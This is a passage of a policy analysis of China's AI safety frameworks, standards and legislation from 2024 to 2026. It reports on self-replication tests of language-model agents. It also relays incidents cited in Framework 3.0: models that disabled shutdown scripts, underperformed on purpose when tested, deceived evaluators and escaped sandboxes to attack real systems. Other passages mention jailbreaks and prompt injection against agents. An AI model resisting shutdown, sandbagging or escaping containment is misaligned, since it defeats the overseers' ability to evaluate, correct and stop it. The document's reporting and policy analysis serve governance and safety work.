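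Among the new countermeasures, TC260 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would automatically cut an AI system off from its tools, network or power when it crosses some limit, and one-click control would presumably let a person do the same by hand. This is a clear improvement on the first edition's general advice about emergency management.

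Tsinghua CISS distinguishes two meanings of *shikong* (loss of control): a system may stop working according to rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to steer and manage it. Emergency stops suit the first much better than the second. If an AI agent in a company's data centre starts deleting files it should leave alone, staff can stop it and investigate. But an emergency stop works only while people still have control of the system. It also can't stop a copy on a server the company doesn't know about, or open-weight models on other people's machines.

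Self-replication is therefore the hardest case for this measure. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 language models as agents in two realistic situations, one where the agent might copy itself to cope with a sudden increase in load and another where it might do so because its operating resources were being reduced. More than half of the models tended towards what the researchers call uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China.

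The second situation is close to a shutdown, since an operator who wants to stop a system may well begin by taking away its resources. The experiment suggests that developers should test an emergency stop on the actual model, in a sandbox, before relying on it. It doesn't show that these models wanted to survive or that they could escape a well-protected network. Researchers could already measure parts of self-replication when Framework 2.0 came out, although TC260 wrote about it as a future development.

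The appendix on trustworthy AI also says organisations should set up a "human control system" at "critical stages of AI systems", so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". This works best for important decisions that can be made slowly. A doctor, for example, can read an AI system's recommendation, disagree and choose another treatment. The operator of an electricity grid may have only a few seconds to approve an action, and somebody who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour will probably stop reading them, so neither has much control even though they formally make the decision.

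"Critical stages" also needs interpretation. For a product, the phrase most naturally means the moment before the product does something that people can't easily undo. For a foundation model, it might include deciding to start a large training run or to give the model internet access. That reading would bring the appendix much closer to addressing the risk TC260 describes, but a developer could just as easily apply the phrase only to finished products.

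Both kinds of control depend on knowing what a model can do, and TC260 calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer find this particularly notable because the science of measuring AI risks is still immature everywhere and China lags behind the United States in testing for frontier risks. AI Safety in China reported that in February 2026 CAICT added tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI safety benchmark. CAICT answers to a different ministry from the CAC, and the timing alone doesn't show that Framework 2.0 prompted the change. But the new tests cover the kind of risk that the content assessment for filing leaves out.

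### Five levels of risk

Framework 1.0 sorted risks by type and mentioned grading AI systems only as a concept. The second edition has an appendix on grading the risks themselves. The assessor considers the system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its application, then assigns one of five risk levels, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

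Framework 2.0's grading of AI risks is new for China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Asia Society's observation that no Chinese regulation has formally set up a risk classification like that of the EU's AI Act, and that the government's implicit ranking puts control of information first. None of the three factors in Framework 2.0 concerns political content, so in principle a dangerous system that never discusses politics can receive the highest grade.

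Two hypothetical systems show how the scheme might work. One is an AI controller for a provincial electricity grid, and the other is a very capable foundation model that a company uses only for its own research.

| | Grid controller | Laboratory model |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | Narrow: balances supply and demand, and can do nothing else | Very high: plans and carries out long research projects |
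| Nature of application | Critical infrastructure | Internal research, some of it in biology |
| Scale of application | A province of 40 million people | 50 employees |
| Plausible grade | Major | Anything from moderate to extremely serious |

A grade of "major" seems reasonable for the grid controller. It isn't very intelligent, but the other two factors are high, since a serious fault could cut off power to hospitals and factories across the province. An assessor might choose "considerable" if human operators can take over quickly, or "extremely serious" if the neighbouring provinces depend on the same grid.

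The laboratory model's risk level depends almost entirely on how the assessor weighs the factors. An assessor who averages them may choose "moderate" or "considerable", because only 50 people use the model and all of them are employees. One who goes by the most worrying factor will choose one of the top two levels, because a highly capable model that helps with biology could do great damage if even one user misused it or if it escaped once.

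Each factor is also open to interpretation. "Intelligence" could mean examination scores, the length of the tasks a system can complete alone, or its skill in a few dangerous fields, and these measures can rank systems differently. "Internal research" as an application could be harmless or dangerous, depending on the subject of the research. Scale could mean the number of users, the number of copies running, or the number of other products that depend on the model.

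The scheme suits products better than foundation models, because two of its three factors describe an application, and a foundation model may have no applications yet or thousands of them. If the company in the example published its model's weights, the scale would go from 50 people to an unknown number and the applications would become impossible to list, even though the model hadn't changed. A developer would have to grade the model by its likely uses before publishing the weights, because it couldn't recall them if the grade later rose.

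It is also unclear who should do the grading. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and explain that TC260 wants the regulators of individual sectors to adapt it. An energy regulator can do that for grid controllers, but a general-purpose model in a laboratory doesn't belong to any sector. It could easily go ungraded, although the CAC would be an obvious candidate to grade it.

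Even the highest grade has no legal consequences under the framework. TC260 started work on a formal grading standard within ten days. Whether the grades affect companies will depend mostly on that standard and on how regulators use it.

### How Wang Yingchun and Hong Yanqing read it

Two Chinese scholars wrote commentaries that treat the passages on extreme risk as central. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published one on the CAC's website. Wang called the new edition a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to ensuring that technology stays under human control. Wang described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang also thought the derivative risks extended the framework well beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation", the use of information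 to influence how people think.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Hong wrote that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", with weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. Hong also emphasised how well the document fits with practice abroad, especially on labelling AI-generated content, and presented it as a "China solution" for global governance.

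These readings deserve attention because scholars who explain a new policy on official platforms usually understand what its sponsors want to stress. For the same reason, they are unlikely to dwell on weak countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer warn that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to how officials will carry out the framework. Hong also slightly overstates what the second edition added on existential risks, since the first had already listed both weapons and AI that tries to seize control. The 2025 edition changed the prominence of these subjects and, for loss of control, the countermeasures.

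Other Chinese institutions are less worried, or worried about different things. In a long report on AI safety, the think tank that tested coding models accepted that artificial general intelligence could bring a risk of losing control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By contrast, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, named two global dangers. One was loss of control over self-learning AI, and the other was that technological uncertainty could lead great powers to misjudge each other.

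Wang and Hong describe a view that has real support among Chinese experts but is not a settled order of priorities. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 and expect control of political content to remain the top priority, as it has been in China's binding rules. They also judge that China currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both practice and rhetoric.

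### Domestic roadmap or diplomacy

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience of standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. They also take seriously the possibility that its main purpose was to show other governments that China is responsible. If so, the passages on weapons and human control would be weak evidence about future Chinese rules.

There is considerable evidence that TC260 wrote the framework with a foreign audience in mind. According to the preface, TC260 wrote the first edition to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to "promote consensus and coordinated efforts of AI safety governance among governments". Both editions came with an official English translation. TC260 also asks for international cooperation several times, for example in sharing information about new AI threats.

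At the framework's release, a CNCERT official said the new edition would support cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and help share the benefits of AI worldwide, according to China Daily. Geopolitechs notes that the text itself calls for work on global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS.

Sheehan and Singer base their argument partly on timing. The CAC presented the framework at a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. At the UN, China instead introduced its "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", a fairly vague invitation to copy its approach to spreading AI through the economy. The timing is suggestive, but a regulator may simply prefer to announce things at its own annual event, and the first edition, which had obvious diplomatic aims, was released there too. China also raised similar themes at the UN without the framework.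 On 24 September, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI must stay under human control at all times and called for cooperation against its misuse by terrorists.

They also cite the first edition's record of leading to domestic standards. But the finished standards they mention are on labelling AI-generated content, and work on those had already begun when the first edition appeared. The record is therefore weak evidence that the framework itself produces new rules.

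The framework's contents are the strongest evidence that it is aimed at a domestic audience. They include a grading scheme that Chinese sector regulators are supposed to adapt and advice on checking third-party tools before deployment, neither of which is useful to foreign diplomats. Geopolitechs also expects the CAC to concentrate on regulation at home while the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has proposed, represents China and its partners abroad.

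A document can serve both purposes, and Sheehan and Singer allow for that when they describe the framework as a way for China to lead by example. Their conclusion still matters for how seriously a Chinese developer should take the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told Chinese state television in 2026 that it is not mandatory law but a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. The 2025 edition gives regulators something to measure on weapons data and emergency stops, but very little on malicious open-weight models. A regulator who wanted a developer to do more before publishing its weights would have to find that requirement elsewhere.

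## Standards, emergency guidance and legislation in 2025

In 2025, TC260 drew up a plan for AI safety standards and issued a guide to emergencies, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law, and the government changed its plans for a single AI law. Catastrophic risk appeared mostly in plans rather than finished texts. TC260 proposed standards on loss of control and AI agents, but its finished emergency guide only touches on cyberattacks, and the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law places no duties on developers.

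### A plan for standards

The draft AI Safety Standards System 1.0, which TC260 opened for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025, is a catalogue of existing, unfinished and planned standards. It shows which of the Framework's warnings TC260 meant to turn into detailed requirements, but it isn't itself something a company can comply with. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists groups of standards for basic concepts, security management, key technologies, and testing and evaluation, among others. An annex matches the standards to the seven categories of risk in Framework 1.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025).

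Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts 24 current and future standards in the draft. It lists approved or unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and planned ones on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment, agents and guardrails (controls that limit what an AI system can do). It does not name weapons misuse as a planned subject, although a risk assessment standard could cover it.

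The plans for loss of control were probably at a very early stage. SESEC counted 16 documents on AI security that TC260 had published and eight in development. Those also add up to 24, so the standards on loss of control may not have had a drafting project. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on the most relevant proposal, an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" meant to address loss of control.

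TC260 has since finished the documents it was already drafting, but few of the new ones:

| Subject | January 2025 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services, training data, annotation | In development | Finished in April 2025, without specific tests for catastrophic risk |
| Emergency response | Draft guide | Finished in September 2025 |
| Risk assessment | Planned | Draft grading standard in July 2026 |
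| Agent safety | Planned | A priority for 2026, with some draft guidance |
| Guardrails | Planned | A priority for 2026 |
| Loss of control | Planned | Not a separate priority for 2026 |

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a parallel programme. Its new AI standards committee published a draft plan in March 2025 that included risk classification, agents and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its answers). The committee intended to finish within two to three years, so much of this work isn't due until 2027 or 2028. The committee produces industry standards, which rank below national ones.

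### The grading standard

TC260 published a draft of its grading standard on 15 July 2026, nearly ten months after it began looking for organisations to write one. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), a developer or operator first classifies an AI application by where people use it, what task it performs and how capable and autonomous it is. They then consider how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and assign one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major".

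When more than one grade is possible, the highest applies. This settles how to weigh the factors, which Framework 2.0 left open. The rule suits catastrophic risk well, but an assessor who thinks an escape or a biological attack is extremely unlikely could still choose a low grade.

A bigger limitation is that the draft covers AI applications, such as a hospital's diagnostic system or a bank's chatbot, and probably not a laboratory's foundation model with no product built on it. The model's capability would start to count when a company used it in an application, after the developer had decided whether to train it or publish its weights.

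One of the draft's five risk domains covers cognition and "derivative" risks. Framework 2.0 put loss of control in that class, so it would fit naturally in the standard. The draft would be a recommended standard and sets no stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements for the higher grades, though China Briefing expects that regulators might eventually add them.

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. China Briefing takes the 14-month comment period as a sign that TC260 wants a lot of input from industry. An error in the year seems at least as likely, because 13 September 2026 was 60 days after publication, a common comment period for draft national standards. Even with the 2026 deadline, a final version by the end of that year would have been unusually quick. GB/T 45654 took 11 months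 from national draft to final text.

### A working group for AI safety and new guidance on agents

TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety, WG9, on 20 March 2026. A group that also dealt with quantum computing had previously done most of this work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers had tested models for self-replication. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security.

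AI Safety in China reported that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. Four days later, TC260 published more practical priorities: grading, companies' security capabilities, AI that imitates human companionship, agents, guardrails and data protection. TC260 had not yet updated the Standards System to match Framework 2.0, and Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, expected that to be one of WG9's first tasks. Concordia AI later joined the group, so it has inside knowledge but also some interest in WG9's success.

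More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's second meeting in May 2026 and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Agents have received the most attention. An agent carries out tasks on its own, for example by using a computer, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output. An agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could cause it to leak data. TC260 responded with a draft guide on using OpenClaw safely, from installation to removal. Digital Policy Alert recorded that TC260 also opened a two-week consultation in July on how agents should interact securely.

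TC260's main work on the subject is a 90-page report, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report covers 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. It deals mostly with problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but it recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control.

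TC260 produced guidance on OpenClaw within weeks, while the guardrails guide it proposed in January 2025 was still only a priority more than a year later. It evidently works fastest when a popular product is already causing problems. This approach is poorly suited to loss of control, because a standard might be needed to prevent the first serious incident.

### The Politburo's call for emergency response

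On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the official summary called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) describes this as one of the most specific statements about AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then.

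The summary didn't specify what kind of emergency the leaders meant. It didn't mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public. GB/T 45654-2025, which includes tests of content, has the same date as the session.

Other documents from the first half of 2025 also treated AI as a public safety issue. In February, the government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan with one that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. In May, the State Council's information office published China's first white paper on national security, which called for AI safety oversight and evaluation, faster AI-related legislation and "rapid and effective response". AI Safety in China noted that the white paper named no specific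 types of AI risk, and that it warned about both AI and biotechnology but did not discuss how people might use them together.

On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, repeated the Politburo's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The specific effects Jiang mentioned were on the economy, employment and income distribution, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The leadership clearly wants an emergency system for AI, but its statements give officials little reason to design one around weapons or loss of control.

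### The emergency-response guide

TC260 published a practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services on 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0. The guide closely fits the Politburo's request, but the project began before that session. TC260 had released a draft on 18 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). A more likely origin is the CAC director's promise of emergency-response standards in August 2024, after the Third Plenum.

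AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

- **Content security:** harmful or illegal output, including advice on hacking, cyberattacks or data theft.
- **Data security:** leaks, tampering and poisoned training data.
- **Cyberattacks:** attacks on the AI service itself, such as tampering with the model or flooding the service with traffic until it fails.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories and gives these three as examples, so the guide probably also has several smaller categories.

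The provider grades an incident by the business losses, the harm to society and the importance of the services or data affected. Level 1, "especially major", includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Levels 3 and 4 are "significant" and "general".

The guide advises providers to prepare for incidents by appointing a response team, holding drills and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. During an incident, they should contain the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model, and report significant incidents to regulators. Afterwards, they should review what happened and update their plans. A practice guide can't create a legal duty to report, but Article 14 of the Interim Measures already requires providers to report illegal content, so the guide partly explains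 how to meet an existing obligation.

Suppose a public chatbot has 20 million users. Someone finds a way around its refusals, gets it to write working ransomware and posts the method online. Within two days, criminals have used ransomware made this way to lock the files of three hospitals.

This is a content incident, even though the harm comes from a cyberattack, because the guide's cyberattack category covers attacks on the AI service. The business losses are small if the company only has to suspend the chatbot for a day, but the harm to society is serious because the hospitals may have to turn patients away. Level 2 seems reasonable, but an assessor who looked mainly at the company's own service might choose level 3. The company would suspend the chatbot or its coding functions, retrain the model to refuse such requests, report to the regulator and add the method to its tests.

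The guide handles this case fairly well because the damage is visible and the company can switch the chatbot off. It works much less well for the dangers in the Framework:

| Scenario | Problem with applying the guide |
|---|---|
| A chatbot helps one user grow a dangerous pathogen | There may be no visible loss or harm until the user releases it, so the incident could get the lowest grade or go unnoticed |
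| Criminals retrain an open-weight model for attacks on power stations | The developer does not run the criminals' copies and can't suspend them |
| A model copies itself out of a laboratory's test system | The guide is for service providers, and the laboratory may not offer a service |
| Thieves steal the weights of an unreleased model | This resembles a data leak, but the grading criteria do not include what the model could do in the thieves' hands |

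*AI Safety in China* found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide, and none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. It suggests that the same procedures could later support a response to more extreme risks. That is plausible for the response teams and reporting channels, which a company would need in any serious emergency. The severity levels would need more work, because they mostly measure damage that has already happened. For a pathogen or an escaped model, the severity level would also have to reflect the damage that could follow.

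TC260 has since moved slightly closer to the Framework's advice on loss of control. By January 2026 it was recommending that organisations deploying AI plan for one-click takeover, rollback to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. This turns the "one-click control" of Framework 2.0 into ordinary operational advice, but the advice is again for deployed applications.

### The revised Cybersecurity Law

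On 28 October 2025 China revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017, adding an article on AI. The law ranks above every other text in which the authorities could have dealt with AI risk that year.

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, and encouraging the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article is in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity, and it places no binding obligations on developers. AI Safety in China reached the same conclusion and also found that the article does not directly address misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

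The revision increased penalties for violations in data handling, prohibited content and cross-border data transfers, according to China Briefing. A developer could still have no duty under this law to test whether its model can break into a power company's network.

Article 20 may matter more for future rules. The CAC must base its rules on higher law, and until 2025 it relied on statutes that did not mention AI risk assessment. It could now cite Article 20 to require safety tests for powerful models. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told Legal Daily that the new provisions give a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, 2026). His claim fairly describes what the CAC might build on the article, but a general promise by the state is a weak basis for imposing obligations on companies.

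### What happened to the AI Law

China's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 promised a draft AI Law. The wording then became much vaguer, and firmer again in 2026:

| Year | State Council's plan | National People's Congress' plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Prepare a draft AI Law for submission to the legislature | "Legislative projects" on the healthy development of AI |
| 2025 | Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI | Much the same as in 2024 |
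| 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI | Carry out research and drafting promptly, with review when appropriate |

The 2025 wording seemed to retreat from a comprehensive AI law, which China Briefing describes as removed from the agenda in favour of pilots, standards and targeted rules. In March 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee had promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

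Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of one of the scholarly proposals for an AI law, disagreed in two newspaper essays. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Zhang argued that legislative plans need not be followed rigidly, and that AI requires changes throughout the legal system rather than one new statute. Lawmakers could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, such as road traffic rules for assisted driving. Regulators could issue short, targeted rules before any comprehensive law.

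In August 2026 the legislature was reviewing revisions to the Road Traffic Safety Law (People's Daily Online, *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which ban virtual partners for minors. The same month, ten bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review the ethics of AI projects. Unlike the Interim Measures, these measures cover research before any public launch. Their effect on catastrophic risk will depend on what the committees have to examine, and supporting standards on risk assessment and review procedures were still being planned that spring.

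Zhang Linghan's account does less to explain why the promised draft has not appeared. Disagreement probably caused some of the delay. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, warning that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. One also argued that conditions were "not ripe".

The government has nonetheless become more definite about its plans. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and on safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) also reported that China still had no unified national AI law.

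If China passes an AI law, it could be the first binding Chinese text to deal directly with catastrophic risks from foundation models. CASS scholars have outlined a new version of their model law that would require developers to monitor, assess and prevent "extreme safety risks" from foundation models. It would also apply to agents. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, where the other early proposal originated, have called for accountability for extreme risks, including misuse and loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, these publications make it more likely that an eventual law would cover such risks.

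But these are scholars' proposals, and other influential experts have different priorities. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), China Daily's excerpts from the Legal Daily interview, lists better access to data and computing power, clearer liability, international cooperation, and a firmer legal basis for algorithm registration and security assessments as goals for the next three to five years. Moving the current assessments into a statute would make them harder to ignore, but they would still mainly test content unless lawmakers also changed what companies have to test.

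## How the three editions of the framework differ on catastrophic risk

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan. The English version has about 80 pages, up from fewer than 30 in 2024. The biggest substantive change concerns loss of control, which TC260 described in 2024 as something that might happen one day. It now cites reports of existing models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside systems. TC260 also now expects that an AI agent could start a cyberattack by itself.

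In the table below, a change of substance adds a new danger, cause or countermeasure, while a change of placement only moves existing material.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI lowers the skill needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles; developers should exclude sensitive data | Training data and retrieval are both sources of the knowledge; same advice on excluding data | General principles call for study of norms on catastrophic risks, without naming weapons | Substance in 2025, but only in the description of the risk |
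| Cyberattack | People use AI to attack more easily | Criminals can also train "malicious models" from open ones | Agents may attack without being told to; traditional defences may fail | Substance in 2025 and 2026 |
| Loss of control | Last of the ethical risks, "in the future" | A governing principle and a derivative risk; emergency stops | Also an inherent risk of models, with reported cases | Placement and a new countermeasure in 2025; substance in 2026 |
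| Open-weight models | Open-source release recommended; flaws spread from foundation models in general | Flaws spread from open models; criminals can retrain them | Safeguards can be removed, and nobody can repair every copy | Substance in both years |
| Grading | A concept only | Five levels based on three factors | The same three factors, with countermeasures to match the grade | Mainly substance in 2025 |
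| Who should act | Developers, service providers, users in key areas, general users | Those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI | The same four stages | Mainly arrangement |

### Self-accelerating AI and shared norms

TC260 begins the preface to Framework 3.0 by describing a year of technical progress in which foundation models got better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and complex reasoning, and agents got better at using tools and working across applications. As AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks, TC260 expects more automated cyberattacks and more cases where a fault in cyberspace causes damage in the physical world.

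The preface then raises a danger that the 2024 text did not mention. TC260 writes that AI is showing a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version, so each round may come faster than the last. English readers may get a weaker impression of this passage, because the summary printed with the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) refers to a trend that AI "may show", while the Chinese (已显现出) means that AI has already shown it.

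Faster progress would make safety testing harder even if each model were no more dangerous than the last. If a thorough test takes three months, a developer that releases a model every six months can finish testing one before releasing the next. If the gap shrinks to six weeks, two more models will be out before the first test ends.

TC260 is less definite about the consequences. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control, and it recommends attention and vigilance. The preface gives no example or measurement of the acceleration, so it is good evidence of official concern but not of how far the trend has gone. It also doesn't specify how much automation would be too much for a developer that uses AI for its own research.

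TC260 calls in the general principles for active study of consensus norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. The Chinese text uses the term *zainanxing fengxian* (灾难性风险), making this one of the plainest statements on the subject in any of the three editions. The 2024 principles had nothing like it. But "study" is a weak commitment, and the sentence doesn't define a catastrophic risk, assign the work to anyone or set a date. Promoting innovation is still the "first task" in the same paragraph, much as it was in 2024.

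The norms are probably meant to be at least partly international. Two of the governing principles call for international consensus on AI governance, and one names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as a platform for it. Thorbecke wants the United States and China to act more directly, by slowing their race and setting up channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Such a channel could carry a warning about a particular model within hours, whereas agreeing on norms takes years.

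Either approach needs test results that both sides trust. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed "technological hegemony" among five main AI risks. Wang complained that certain countries invent false test reports to smear other countries' models, according to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report on the state news site 光明网. If Chinese officials regard foreign evaluations as propaganda, a shared norm based on those evaluations will be hard to reach.

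### Models that depart from expected behaviour

The most important new text on loss of control is clause 2.1.1(d), on behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. The model may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 classes these behaviours as an inherent risk of models, in the same group as hallucination.

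A box beside the clause describes three kinds of reported incident. Some models were told to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. A third group exploited a vulnerability or configuration error to leave an isolated test environment and break into real systems outside it to improve their test scores.

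TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no model, developer or date. It also doesn't say how often the behaviour occurred or what instructions the models had. The instructions matter most for the shutdown cases, because a model's resistance is weaker evidence if it was told to finish its task at any cost. The break-ins are the most serious of the three because they affected systems that were not part of a test.

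Wang had described very similar events two weeks earlier. Wang said several technology giants had reported models getting out of control, including agents that bypassed sandboxes during safety evaluations and attacked real production systems. Wang concluded that the risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging and called for high vigilance. The CAC and TC260 evidently shared a view of what was happening, quite possibly based on the same incidents, so neither statement independently confirms the other.

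TC260 concludes from the cases that such behaviour makes AI harder to control, interrupt and evaluate. The evaluation problem affects all the other risks. For example, a model that can complete 60 out of 100 hacking tasks would complete only about 30 if it recognised half of them as tests and failed those on purpose. An evaluator who treats a score of 50 as dangerous would pass it, although its abilities are unchanged. Developers therefore have to look for signs of deliberate underperformance as well as count completed tasks.

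### Loss of control from 2024 to 2026

The title of the 2024 clause places AI's becoming uncontrollable "in the future", and in 2025 TC260 still wrote about a danger to come.

The behaviours in the 2024 clause included self-awareness, power-seeking and the acquisition of outside resources. Only the acquisition of outside resources also appears in the 2026 clause on unexpected behaviour. The other behaviours in the 2026 clause are easier for evaluators to observe. TC260 dropped deception from its service requirements in May 2024, but it has returned in a more specific form, as deception of the people who test a model.

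The explanation of the danger has also changed. The 2024 clause could suggest that AI becomes dangerous once it is conscious or wants power. In the 2026 clause, a model breaks a rule because the rule prevents it from completing its assigned task. The newer explanation is more useful to regulators, because they can test whether an agent respects limits on its permissions but have no accepted test for self-awareness.

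TC260 classed loss of control as an ethical risk of AI applications in 2024 and as a derivative risk in 2025. In 2026 it placed parts of loss of control in all three risk classes: unexpected behaviour is an inherent risk, an agent launching its own cyberattack is an application risk, and AI breaking free of human control is still a derivative risk. As a result, a developer that checks only for inherent risks before release would now come across part of the problem, which it could have missed under the 2025 classification.

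TC260 still describes full loss of control over AI only as a possibility, writing that AI "may even" break free of humans. A model that disables a shutdown script has defeated one safeguard, but its operators can presumably still cut the power. Across the three editions, the evidence for the early steps toward loss of control has therefore changed, while the final outcome remains as hypothetical as it was in 2024.

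### AI agents

The law scholar Wen Yuheng sees the Framework's attention to agents and robots as a "structural shift" in AI governance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen explains that the internet projected real life into a virtual space, whereas agents act in that space and change things in the real world.

TC260 names agents' loss of behavioural control as a prominent risk in its fifth governing principle, and describes four groups of more specific risks:

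- **Identity and permissions:** somebody steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands its instructions, strays from the task or has its goal hijacked.
- **Tools:** an attacker takes over or corrupts a tool that the agent uses, or the data that the tool returns.
- **Memory:** the agent keeps information it should not, remembers it wrongly, or has its memory poisoned or stolen.

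Most of these are ordinary security problems, and a company can deal with many of them by limiting an agent's access. The group on reasoning and planning is the most relevant to loss of control because these problems can occur without an attacker. If a company tells an agent to free up storage space, for instance, the agent might delete the only backup of the customer database because no one thought to forbid it.

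Framework 3.0 also has an appendix on managing agent risk. At nine pages in Chinese, it is the longest of the three appendices and three times as long as the one on grading, which shows how much attention agents now get. TC260 had done some of the groundwork for it in its earlier report on agents.

A further section covers embodied AI, such as robots and vehicles. In its most serious scenario, one machine in a warehouse, a factory or a fleet of connected vehicles gets out of control, and the others react to it, causing a chain of accidents. In 2024 TC260 mentioned self-driving only briefly, as a use of AI in which errors could endanger people.

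### Cyberattack

In all the attacks TC260 described in 2024, a person was in charge. The 2026 edition has three clauses on attacks, and only the first is mainly about human attackers. In that clause, TC260 warns that someone can now carry out a complex attack by giving orders in ordinary language, or even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.

In the second clause, TC260 fears that traditional security products will fail structurally. These products compare activity with fixed rules and samples of known attacks, but an AI attacker can keep changing its methods until nothing matches. TC260 adds that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. Wang made nearly the same argument on 1 September, saying that some frontier models had become so good at finding flaws that a defence built around patching vulnerabilities needs rethinking.

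The third clause is the main change from 2024. TC260 describes an agent that breaks a rule while pursuing a legitimate task, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. In a severe case, this could cause a widespread incident without warning. A second box supports this with research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broke out of their test environment and connected to outside networks.

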